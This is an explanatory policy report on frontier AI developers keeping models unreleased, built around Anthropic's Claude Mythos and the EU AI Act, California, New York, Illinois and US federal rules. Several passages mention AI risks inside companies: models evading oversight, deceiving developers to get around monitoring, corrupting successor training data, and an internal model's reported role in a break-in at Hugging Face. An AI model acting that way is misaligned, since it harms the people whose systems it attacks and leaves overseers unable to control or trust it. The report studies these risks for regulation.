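# Keeping frontier AI models unreleased to avoid regulation triggered by release

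## Where release falls in the life of a frontier model, and the argument about withholding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds one usually works with it for months before outsiders can use it, and some models never reach outsiders. Release means making a model available to the general public, or to any customer who wants it. Several laws tie duties to release, such as publishing an assessment of the model's risks. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff, or shares it only with a few chosen organisations, may avoid or delay some of those duties.

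Withholding means not releasing a finished model, whether it stays inside the company or goes only to selected partners. Apart from any legal reason, developers may withhold a model because it is dangerous in the wrong hands, too expensive to serve to millions of people, or too useful to share with competitors. The policy question is whether rules that begin at release give developers another reason to withhold, and whether some of the risk then arises inside the company instead.

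### From training to release

Developers build a model in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of data, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into a usable assistant. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the US company Anthropic, describes this sequence. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Claude Mythos Preview was trained on data from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A developer can therefore use a model to generate training data for later models, even if the model has no customers.

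During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate copies of the model, known as snapshots. Some versions have no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of this kind, made from an earlier snapshot, for the biological-risk tests that took longest. The developer's main gain at this stage is knowledge of how capable the model is and where it fails. A dangerous capability can exist in a version no customer will ever use, which complicates regulation.

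Internal use is a company's use of a model it built for its own work. Many writers call this internal deployment, including Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. It can start before the developer has settled on a final version. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company's staff used Mythos Preview for research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with people closely involved and sometimes with the model running largely on its own. The research uses matter most commercially, because a model that speeds up the engineers building its successor gives the company a lead that can grow. Some internal tools never go on sale. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and kept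 for its own engineers.

Selective access means giving a model only to chosen outside organisations. The developer can charge them and learn how the model performs on real systems while controlling who may use it. Release lets the developer sell to the whole market, but it also gives competitors access to the model and lets them try to train their own models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.

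A developer can stop at any of these stages and usually has several models at different ones. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best released one. Delaney and Acharya noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model, which had performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, for some months more.

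### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic's documents give dates for most of the steps for Claude Mythos, and press reports add one that the company had not meant to make public.

- 24 February: Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. Before doing so it held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.
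- 26 March: the public learned of the model by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that "early access customers" were already testing the model.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch post for a programme that gives selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. It published the system card on the same day. Many partners had by then used the model "for several weeks", so April is the date of the announcement and not of the first outside access.
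- 2 June: in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the number of initial partners at roughly 50 and said it was adding about 150 organisations.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and offered the existing partners a less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported the launch that day. A federal order later interrupted access to Fable 5, which Anthropic has since restored.

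The model that reached the public fifteen weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview was a different one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. They share the same underlying weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and in June it offered the partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade. Mythos Preview thus went through internal use and selective access but had no general release before its successor arrived.

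Anthropic got value from the model. Staff used it heavily, and once partners had used up $100 million in free credits, the company planned to charge them $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). Fable 5 went on sale at $10 for input and $50 for output. The higher price is little guide to total revenue because the model had fewer buyers, and much of the early partner use brought in no money because the credits covered it.

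Nothing in these documents suggests that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back to avoid a legal duty. The company said its main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and added in a footnote that its own safety policy had not required the decision. The leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a developer can use a frontier model for months without releasing it, but it is not evidence that regulation causes developers to do so.

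### Release-triggered rules and regulatory arbitrage

A trigger is the event that starts a legal duty. Training a model above a certain size can be a trigger, and so can internal use or release. A release-triggered rule imposes duties only once the developer releases or sells the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets different disclosure triggers for public deployment and internal use. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* reproduces the relevant text from version 3.0, which was in force when staff began using Mythos Preview. If the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. For a model in internal use, it must do so only if it determines that the model could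 pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and it has 30 days from that determination to publish.

The policy does not define "public deployment" or set a deadline for making the determination about internal models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, weeks after the first partners had access. The post makes a fairly strong case that this earlier access should already have counted as public deployment, and treats the 30-day duty as an open question. No court will rule on this company policy, but a statute with an undefined trigger would leave the same room for argument.

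Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a rule does not apply, while keeping most of the activity's value. Suppose a labour law binds every firm with 50 or more employees. A firm with 49 that needs another worker can hire a contractor and stay outside the law. The firm gains from this only if the law treats contractors differently from employees and the contractor can do the job nearly as well. If contractors are much worse at the work, the firm will probably hire an employee and accept the law.

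For a frontier model the two courses of action are releasing and withholding. Let *R* be the value that release would add for a company that already uses the model internally and perhaps shares it with partners. Let *W* be the cost of release for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as help to rivals or the computing capacity that customers would take up. Let *D* be the cost of the duties that begin only at release, including any delay they cause. Without the duties, the company releases when *R* is greater than *W*. With them, it releases when *R* is greater than *W* + *D*. The rule changes the decision only in the band between:

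*W* < *R* < *W* + *D*

In a hypothetical case where release would add $100 million and costs unrelated to the duties come to $70 million, release is still worthwhile if the duties cost $10 million, but not if they cost $40 million. If the unrelated costs were $120 million, the company would withhold the model regardless of the rule. If release would add $5 billion, duties on this scale would hardly affect the decision. A duty that also applies to internal use is not counted in *D*, because withholding the model doesn't avoid it.

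### The argument in five premises

The argument that release-triggered rules can backfire runs as follows.

1. Important duties attach to release.
2. A developer can draw much of a model's value without the kind of release that triggers those duties.
3. Escaping or postponing the duties changes the developer's decision in some cases.
4. Internal use carries serious risk of its own.
5. Outsiders see less of internal use than they see of released models.

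Therefore, release-triggered rules move part of the risk into the company instead of removing it.

The closest published version of this argument is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026. It tentatively recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use. It lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that could delay release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a frontier model.

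The first premise depends partly on wording. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that most of the texts use "deploy" in a way that could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that a few definitions expressly include internal use. The broader reading is possible but not yet binding. Wherever a regulator or court adopts it, the duty no longer depends on release, and the argument fails for that law.

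Two arguments that support premise 2 also weaken premise 3. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back on outside access for competitive gain, since a model that automates AI research is worth most to a company whose rivals lack it. Delaney and Acharya ask why a developer would sell competitors a tool that could speed up their research. A company with such a strong commercial motive would withhold the model whatever the rules (*W* is already larger than *R*).

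The case for premise 4 rests on what a model can do inside the company that develops it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a model that carries out AI research helps determine the goals of later models. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, a safety check at its successor's release may come too late. Stix and colleagues add that a company could gather great power unnoticed, and Delaney and Acharya stress theft and sabotage. These arguments mostly concern models more capable than those of 2025, when the latter two works appeared. Anthropic assessed an existing model, Mythos Preview, for six ways it might cause harm from within the company, including corrupting the training data of later models and running persistently outside the company's control. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic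 was judging its own product, though it also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

Mythos is mixed evidence on whether withholding a model keeps it out of public view. Staff had used the model for about a month before the leak and for six weeks before the system card came out. But the system card ran to more than 200 pages, even though Anthropic had decided not to release the model.

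Even if all five premises are granted, the word "move" can mislead, because the company would normally have used the model internally before release anyway. Withholding the model lets that use continue without the reports and tests that release would have triggered, and the company can build a longer lead over what the public has. Computing capacity that would have served customers may also go to research. How much risk this adds depends on how long the company withholds the model and how it uses the model during that time.

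A testing requirement can widen the gap between internal and released models even when the developer acts in good faith. Suppose a law requires two months of testing before release, and a developer complies fully and wants to release as soon as it can. If the tests can start only when the model is finished, release slips by two months while staff keep using the model, perhaps to build the next one. If the developer can run the tests during training, most of the delay disappears.

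Release has dangers too. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release helps other developers speed up their own AI research. It concludes that rules of this kind may be net negative, though the author is "far from confident". Whether such a rule is better than no rule depends on whether it prevents more expected harm from released models than it adds inside companies.

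## European Union law and models that are never sold

The European Union's AI Act appears to support premise 1, the claim that important duties attach to release, but it also applies to some AI that a company uses only for its own work. Its rules for the most capable models bind companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the Union market. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks and others can build them into products, so frontier models qualify. On a first reading, a company that never offers its model to anyone in Europe would owe nothing under these rules. How far the Act covers frontier models used only inside a company is an open legal question.

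The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

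### The wording of the Act

Three terms decide most of the question. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their definitions:

- *Placing on the market* is "the first making available of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", provided that this happens "on the Union market".
- *Making available on the market* is "the supply of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", whether the purpose is "distribution or use on the Union market". The supply must come "in the course of a commercial activity", but the supplier need not charge for it.
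- *Putting into service* is "the supply of an AI system for first use directly to the deployer", meaning the organisation that will use it. Supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" counts as well.

Only the last definition expressly mentions a company's own use, and it applies only to systems. A model is the trained network, and a system combines a model with an interface, tools and other software so that people can use it.

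Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers "providers placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". If a company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the Union, the Act applies to the system, but the article has no equivalent wording for a model.

The difference between models and systems matters because the systemic-risk duties apply to models. The rules for systems mainly ban certain practices, regulate high-risk uses and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. An in-house coding tool could be subject to all of these rules and its owner would have little to do to comply. It is less clear whether using the system also triggers the duties for the model inside it.

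### The case for covering internal use

The fullest published treatment comes from Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary. His main argument has three steps. Staff can do little with a bare model, so a company that wants it to write code or run experiments builds it into a system with computing resources and access to company files. By letting staff in the Union use that system, the company supplies it for its own use and so puts it into service. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply, even though nobody outside the company has used the model. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles.)

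Pistillo's other argument doesn't depend on an AI system. The Commission's handbook on product law, known as the Blue Guide, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. A 2023 EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation expressly counts use in the trader's own business as commercial activity. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, a company that gives its engineers a model for business purposes has placed it on the market. Pistillo himself has doubts about this argument, because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

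He also points out that if the Act excluded internal models and the systems built on them, it would oddly cover a company's narrow in-house tool but not a tool built on its most capable model. An opponent can avoid this result by accepting that the stronger tool counts as a system and denying only that the extra duties for its model apply.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of this analysis, says that internal use triggers the Act, with one narrow exception. Pistillo's chapter calls the question open but reaches nearly the same conclusion. The argument for that conclusion doesn't justify the confidence with which it is stated, mainly because of another sentence in recital 97.

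### The case against, and the replies

Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion holds even where the company has built the model into a system, which is the situation Pistillo relies on. He quotes the sentence in a footnote but does not test his main argument against it.

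If the exclusion overrides the rule on built-in models, internal use that fails either condition still counts. The dispute would then be about what "essential" means. A model that drafts meeting notes is not essential to any product, but one that does much of the engineering on the next product may be. The company could answer that its engineers managed without the model a year earlier.

Opponents can also cite Article 2(1)(a), which does not mention "putting into service" for models, an omission a court could treat as deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also helps them because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a company uses a model only for research and never markets it, this exclusion never ends. Pistillo replies that it ends when the company builds the model into a working system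 and puts the system into service, because recital 97 treats this as placing the model on the market.

This reply relies heavily on recital 97. Under EU case law, a recital can clarify an article but cannot depart from it, and Pistillo himself uses that rule to argue against a broad research exemption in recital 109. An opponent could use the same rule to argue that if Article 2(1)(a) excludes a company's own use of a model, recital 97 cannot include it. Pistillo's side would answer that the recital only explains what "making available" means when the supplier and the user are the same company. Both positions are defensible, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle this.

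One of two further exclusions for research, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for a model that automates AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because "sole" rules out a model with any other purpose and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work on new products or production processes as a separate category.

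Applied to AI, this gives a test of scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the training process for the company's next product would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is loose. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Purpose is also hard to judge, since a general discovery about how networks learn may end up in a product a year later. Still, under any of these readings, a frontier model that staff use for coding, legal work and research would be unlikely to qualify as serving the "sole" purpose of research.

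Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo has the stronger argument here. The exemption covers work done *on* a model, so it does not apply once a company has finished the model and is working *with* it. The distinction is less clear when internal use begins before training ends. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company gave staff several late snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation" and that more staff adopted the model over time. A company could describe such a period as either testing or use.

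### Duties that begin before release

The Act depends less on release than its scope article suggests, at least for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run. The Commission expects providers to estimate the computing power for a run before starting it, and to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously once the run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be well before training ends.

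For such a model, *D* doesn't include the cost of these duties, because it covers only duties that begin at release. Holding the finished model back for six months would not postpone the notification or the risk assessment, though it could postpone the public summary of training data and the information for companies that build on the model.

The early duties have a gap, however. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model "and places it on the market", so a company with no plan to do so can argue that it is not a provider and has nothing to notify. The European Commission describes the notification duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". The duty therefore depends partly on the company's intentions, which are hard to check and can change. Duties that start during training also conflict somewhat with a definition that excludes models still in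 research and development. The most natural way to reconcile them is to apply the duties from the start of training, but only to models intended for the market.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from one pretraining run counts as a single model. If a company sells a restricted version in Europe and keeps a stronger version from the same run for its staff, the risk duties should therefore extend to both. On this view, a company can avoid the duties by withholding a model only if it sells nothing from the same pretraining run in the Union.

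As Pistillo notes, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market in the guidelines also include using a model for internal processes. According to the Commission's FAQ, this applies if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. Recital 97 states the same test as an exclusion. The test comes close to Pistillo's result for much product development, but not for every internal system. The guidelines don't bind providers or the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

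### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers internal use more explicitly than the Act does. As Pistillo sets out, signatories undertake to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and to go ahead with its development, marketing or use only if they find the risk acceptable. The Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which plainly includes use by the company's own staff.

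Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a report on each covered model. The report describes how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also outlines how they plan to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider that ability in their assessments.

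The Code commits only the companies that sign it. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can still face enforcement. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the Code's caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The Code also does not settle which models the Act covers. It is a means of complying with duties that the Act creates, so if an internal model falls outside the Act, a signatory can argue that it falls outside the Code too. Pistillo separates the question of which duties apply to a covered model before its release from the question of whether a model that never reaches the market is covered at all. The Code's broad wording on use addresses only the first question.

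### Three uses of one model

Suppose an American company trains a model well above the 10²⁵ threshold, in a pretraining run that produces no other model, and decides never to release it.

If the company's engineers use the model only for experiments in California and the results stay there, the company very probably has no obligations for this model under Union law: no notification, no risk assessment and no incident reports. It has supplied nothing on the Union market and does not use the model in the Union. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission tied all its examples to the Union market.

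Even if a company never sells its model, the AI Act could apply to it under Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the output of their AI system inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the findings with staff in Europe. Article 2(1)(c) would not by itself bring in the systemic-risk duties, though, because it concerns systems and those duties apply to models. The Commission might also learn of an unreleased model through the Code, since a signatory that plans to use the model to improve a product it already sells in Europe has to say so in its report on that product's model.

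If the company's engineers in Dublin use the same model through the company's coding tool, the tool looks like a system supplied "for own use in the Union", so the rules for systems plausibly apply. There is some doubt, because the model may run on American servers, and Pistillo notes that nobody has settled what "in the Union" means.

Whether the company has duties for the model depends on how the Dublin staff use it. The exclusion for purely internal processes probably applies if they use it to summarise documents for one another. It does not apply if they use it to screen job applicants, because that affects the rights of natural persons. The company would then have to notify the Commission, assess the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and publish a summary of the training data, even if it had never announced the model.

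The company can avoid most of this by blocking access from Dublin. The block would have little effect if nearly all its research staff are in California. This is a simple form of regulatory arbitrage that depends on where staff work and requires no change to the release decision.

**Code for a product sold in the EU.** In this case, the engineers are in California, but the model writes much of the code for software that the company sells to European customers. The Commission's reading supports applying EU law most strongly here, because the internal process serves a product for third parties. If the model's work is essential to that product, all the duties for a systemic-risk model plausibly apply, including notification and continuous risk assessment.

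The company could make two good arguments in reply: that the model is helpful but not essential, a distinction no court has defined, and that it supplied only software to the Union market while the model stayed in California. The Commission might answer that the code is output used in the Union. Slaughter and May describe the Act's provision on output as potentially very broad, since a single AI-generated post shared on European social media could bring its provider under the Act. They add that the Commission has said, in separate guidelines on transparency, that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. The use of code that a company deliberately ships to European customers is neither incidental nor unforeseeable. But the provision on output also covers systems, not models, so the Commission would still need recital 97 to reach the model.

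Blocking one office does not help the company in this third case. The company would have to stop using its best model on products for Europe or stop selling those products there, and either would cost much more than blocking an office.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission offered cooperation, especially to companies that had signed the Code, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules with fines. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict it or withdraw it. The power to order withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on the market, so fines and demands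 for information matter more for internal use.

Article 101 caps the fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The European Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify it of a systemic-risk model, and in that case it treats the provider's duties as having begun when the model met the threshold. A company that wrongly treats an internal model as outside the Act could therefore be liable for every month it relied on that view. The Commission would first have to learn of the model and then show that the Act covers it.

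The legal debate has sharpened since fines became possible. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a September article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that in-house models are outside the law's scope. She wrote it after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played a leading part in July's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

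European institutions' dealings with Claude Mythos show how little practical leverage they had before August. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. It eventually got access. But ENISA does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the episode is weak evidence of what the Commission could now obtain. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test dangerous cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. To test a model that a company keeps entirely in California, the AI Office would also need a legal basis for asking to see it, and on the most likely reading, the Act provides none.

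## United States rules and models kept inside the company

California's law covers a model that a company keeps entirely in the state. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with mostly the same wording. Most duties in the three laws begin when a company trains a frontier model or grows past a certain size. Only the duty to publish a report on a new model begins at release, so Premise 1, the claim that important duties attach to release, is only partly true of these laws. Federal measures depend more on release, although one also stopped some of a developer's employees from using its models.

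### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) received its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026), and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

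All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A company therefore can't avoid the law by having no plans to sell its model, though it might in the EU. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

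| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public, on the company's website | California: 1 January 2026. New York: 1 January 2027. Illinois: 1 January 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the company's website | California: 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois: 1 January 2027 |
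| Internal-use risk summary | A large frontier developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; due every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential. California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: the state's emergency management agency | California: 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois: 1 January 2027 |
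| Incident report | A critical safety incident involving any frontier model; due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same state bodies, and in Illinois also the attorney general | California: 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois: 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Being a large frontier developer; yearly, in Illinois only | The company, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | Illinois: 1 January 2028 |

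Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028 as the start date for the Illinois framework and audit requirements. SB 315 sets no separate date for new-model reports or internal-use summaries, so the act's general start date should apply to them. In 2027, a large developer would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Companies subject to SB 53 will already have a framework.

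The framework sets out how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition covers a model that no outsider has used.

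Several topics that a framework must address directly concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The laws set no standard for what the developer writes on these topics, so a company can make modest commitments and keep them. If it breaks them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

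### What a withheld model escapes in California

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company's own employees are not a third party, so internal use alone is not deployment. It is less clear whether a sister company is a third party, because the law defines "affiliate" for the revenue test but doesn't define "third party". Selective access appears to count as deployment even if the company shares the model with only one outside customer.

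A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that it keeps for its own staff. Every frontier developer that deploys a model must publish a report giving the model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Under SB 53, a large developer that withholds a model must still apply its framework to that model and send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must also report critical incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and let employees who work on safety report serious dangers without retaliation. But the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 does not require a separate summary for each model. The state may still learn something about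 a withheld model's risks, but the public does not get the report that releasing it would have required.

For most companies, avoiding this report is a weak reason to withhold a model. SB 53 lets a developer publish the report on the day of deployment, use a system card in its place, and make redactions to protect trade secrets and security. The law requires no approval or waiting period. The report delays release only if the company hasn't finished writing it, contrary to the worry in *Beware delaying public deployment*. A large developer's framework also requires much of the underlying risk assessment even if the model stays unreleased. The duties that begin at release (*D*) thus add little beyond writing the report and disclosing its contents to rivals and critics. A company that stood to gain $30 million from release after its other costs would hardly give that up to avoid such a report.

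The incident duty covers internal models, but few internal failures would meet its definition. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds make that rare. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An internal model could break into another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face in July, but injure nobody and do less than $1 billion of damage. On the most natural reading of the law, the developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived it in this way.

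The revenue test creates another gap because it ties some duties to sales, even though the law never names sales as a condition. A start-up might raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing. Unless it had a large affiliate, its revenue would be too low for it to count as a large frontier developer. It would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries in any of the three states, and if it kept the model in-house, it would not have to produce a transparency report either. The leading developers can't use this gap because they already sell other models.

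### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53 and divides the duties in the same way, so a company that withholds a model avoids the public report but must still produce the framework, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports. New York is somewhat stricter about the schedule for the summaries. California lets a developer choose any reasonable schedule as long as it tells the state, while in New York the regulator must agree to the schedule.

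New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This duty applies to internal use as well as release, and the regulator can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. But the statement gives only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, so the regulator learns which companies work on frontier models in New York but not which models they have.

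The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the act doesn't cover that model until the company sells access nationwide and people in New York can use it. In practice, a developer with no staff or servers in New York working on a model therefore has no duties under the act for that model before release, even those that lawmakers wrote for internal use. The developer would still have these duties for any other model it offers in the state.

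The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will deploy and operate their systems in those states and across the country. This reasoning is persuasive for released models, but not for a model used only in one office. SB 315 has a similar limit, but the limit applies only to Illinois's own disclosure statement.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue finishes a model in March 2027 and lets only its engineers in San Francisco use it, on servers in California. The company's published framework already covers the model. The company must send California a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally within three months, but it has no obligations to New York for the model. The public might not know that the model exists until the company releases it. If the company does so in September, it must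 publish a transparency report by the day of release, and New York's RAISE Act begins to apply.

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit. A large developer must hire a third party to check that it complied with the part of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor may see any material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, so it can compare the developer's summaries of internal use with its records. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

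To meet objections, California legislators dropped from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment also removed a requirement for third-party auditors from the New York bill. Illinois does require an audit, and because the requirement depends on the company's size, a developer can't avoid it by withholding a model.

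Parts of SB 315 are still written as if models will be released. A company must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years", so the period is unclear if the company never deploys the model. The act also excludes from "deploy" any access given mainly for "researching" the model, an exception that California and New York don't have.

### Federal review before release

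President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to create a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most capable models before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of cyber capability.

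The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described the 30 days as coming before a broader release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) more exactly place the period before release to "trusted partners". A developer that follows the scheme therefore couldn't postpone the review by starting with a small group of customers. A company that uses a model only internally never reaches the point at which developers are expected to submit it. Developers may consult the government about a model still under development, but that is voluntary too.

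Taft quotes a clause under which the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives the clause less weight because the order also sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review period that could remain in place. Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A company that expects trouble if it refuses the review may treat it as a necessary step before release, even though no law requires it.

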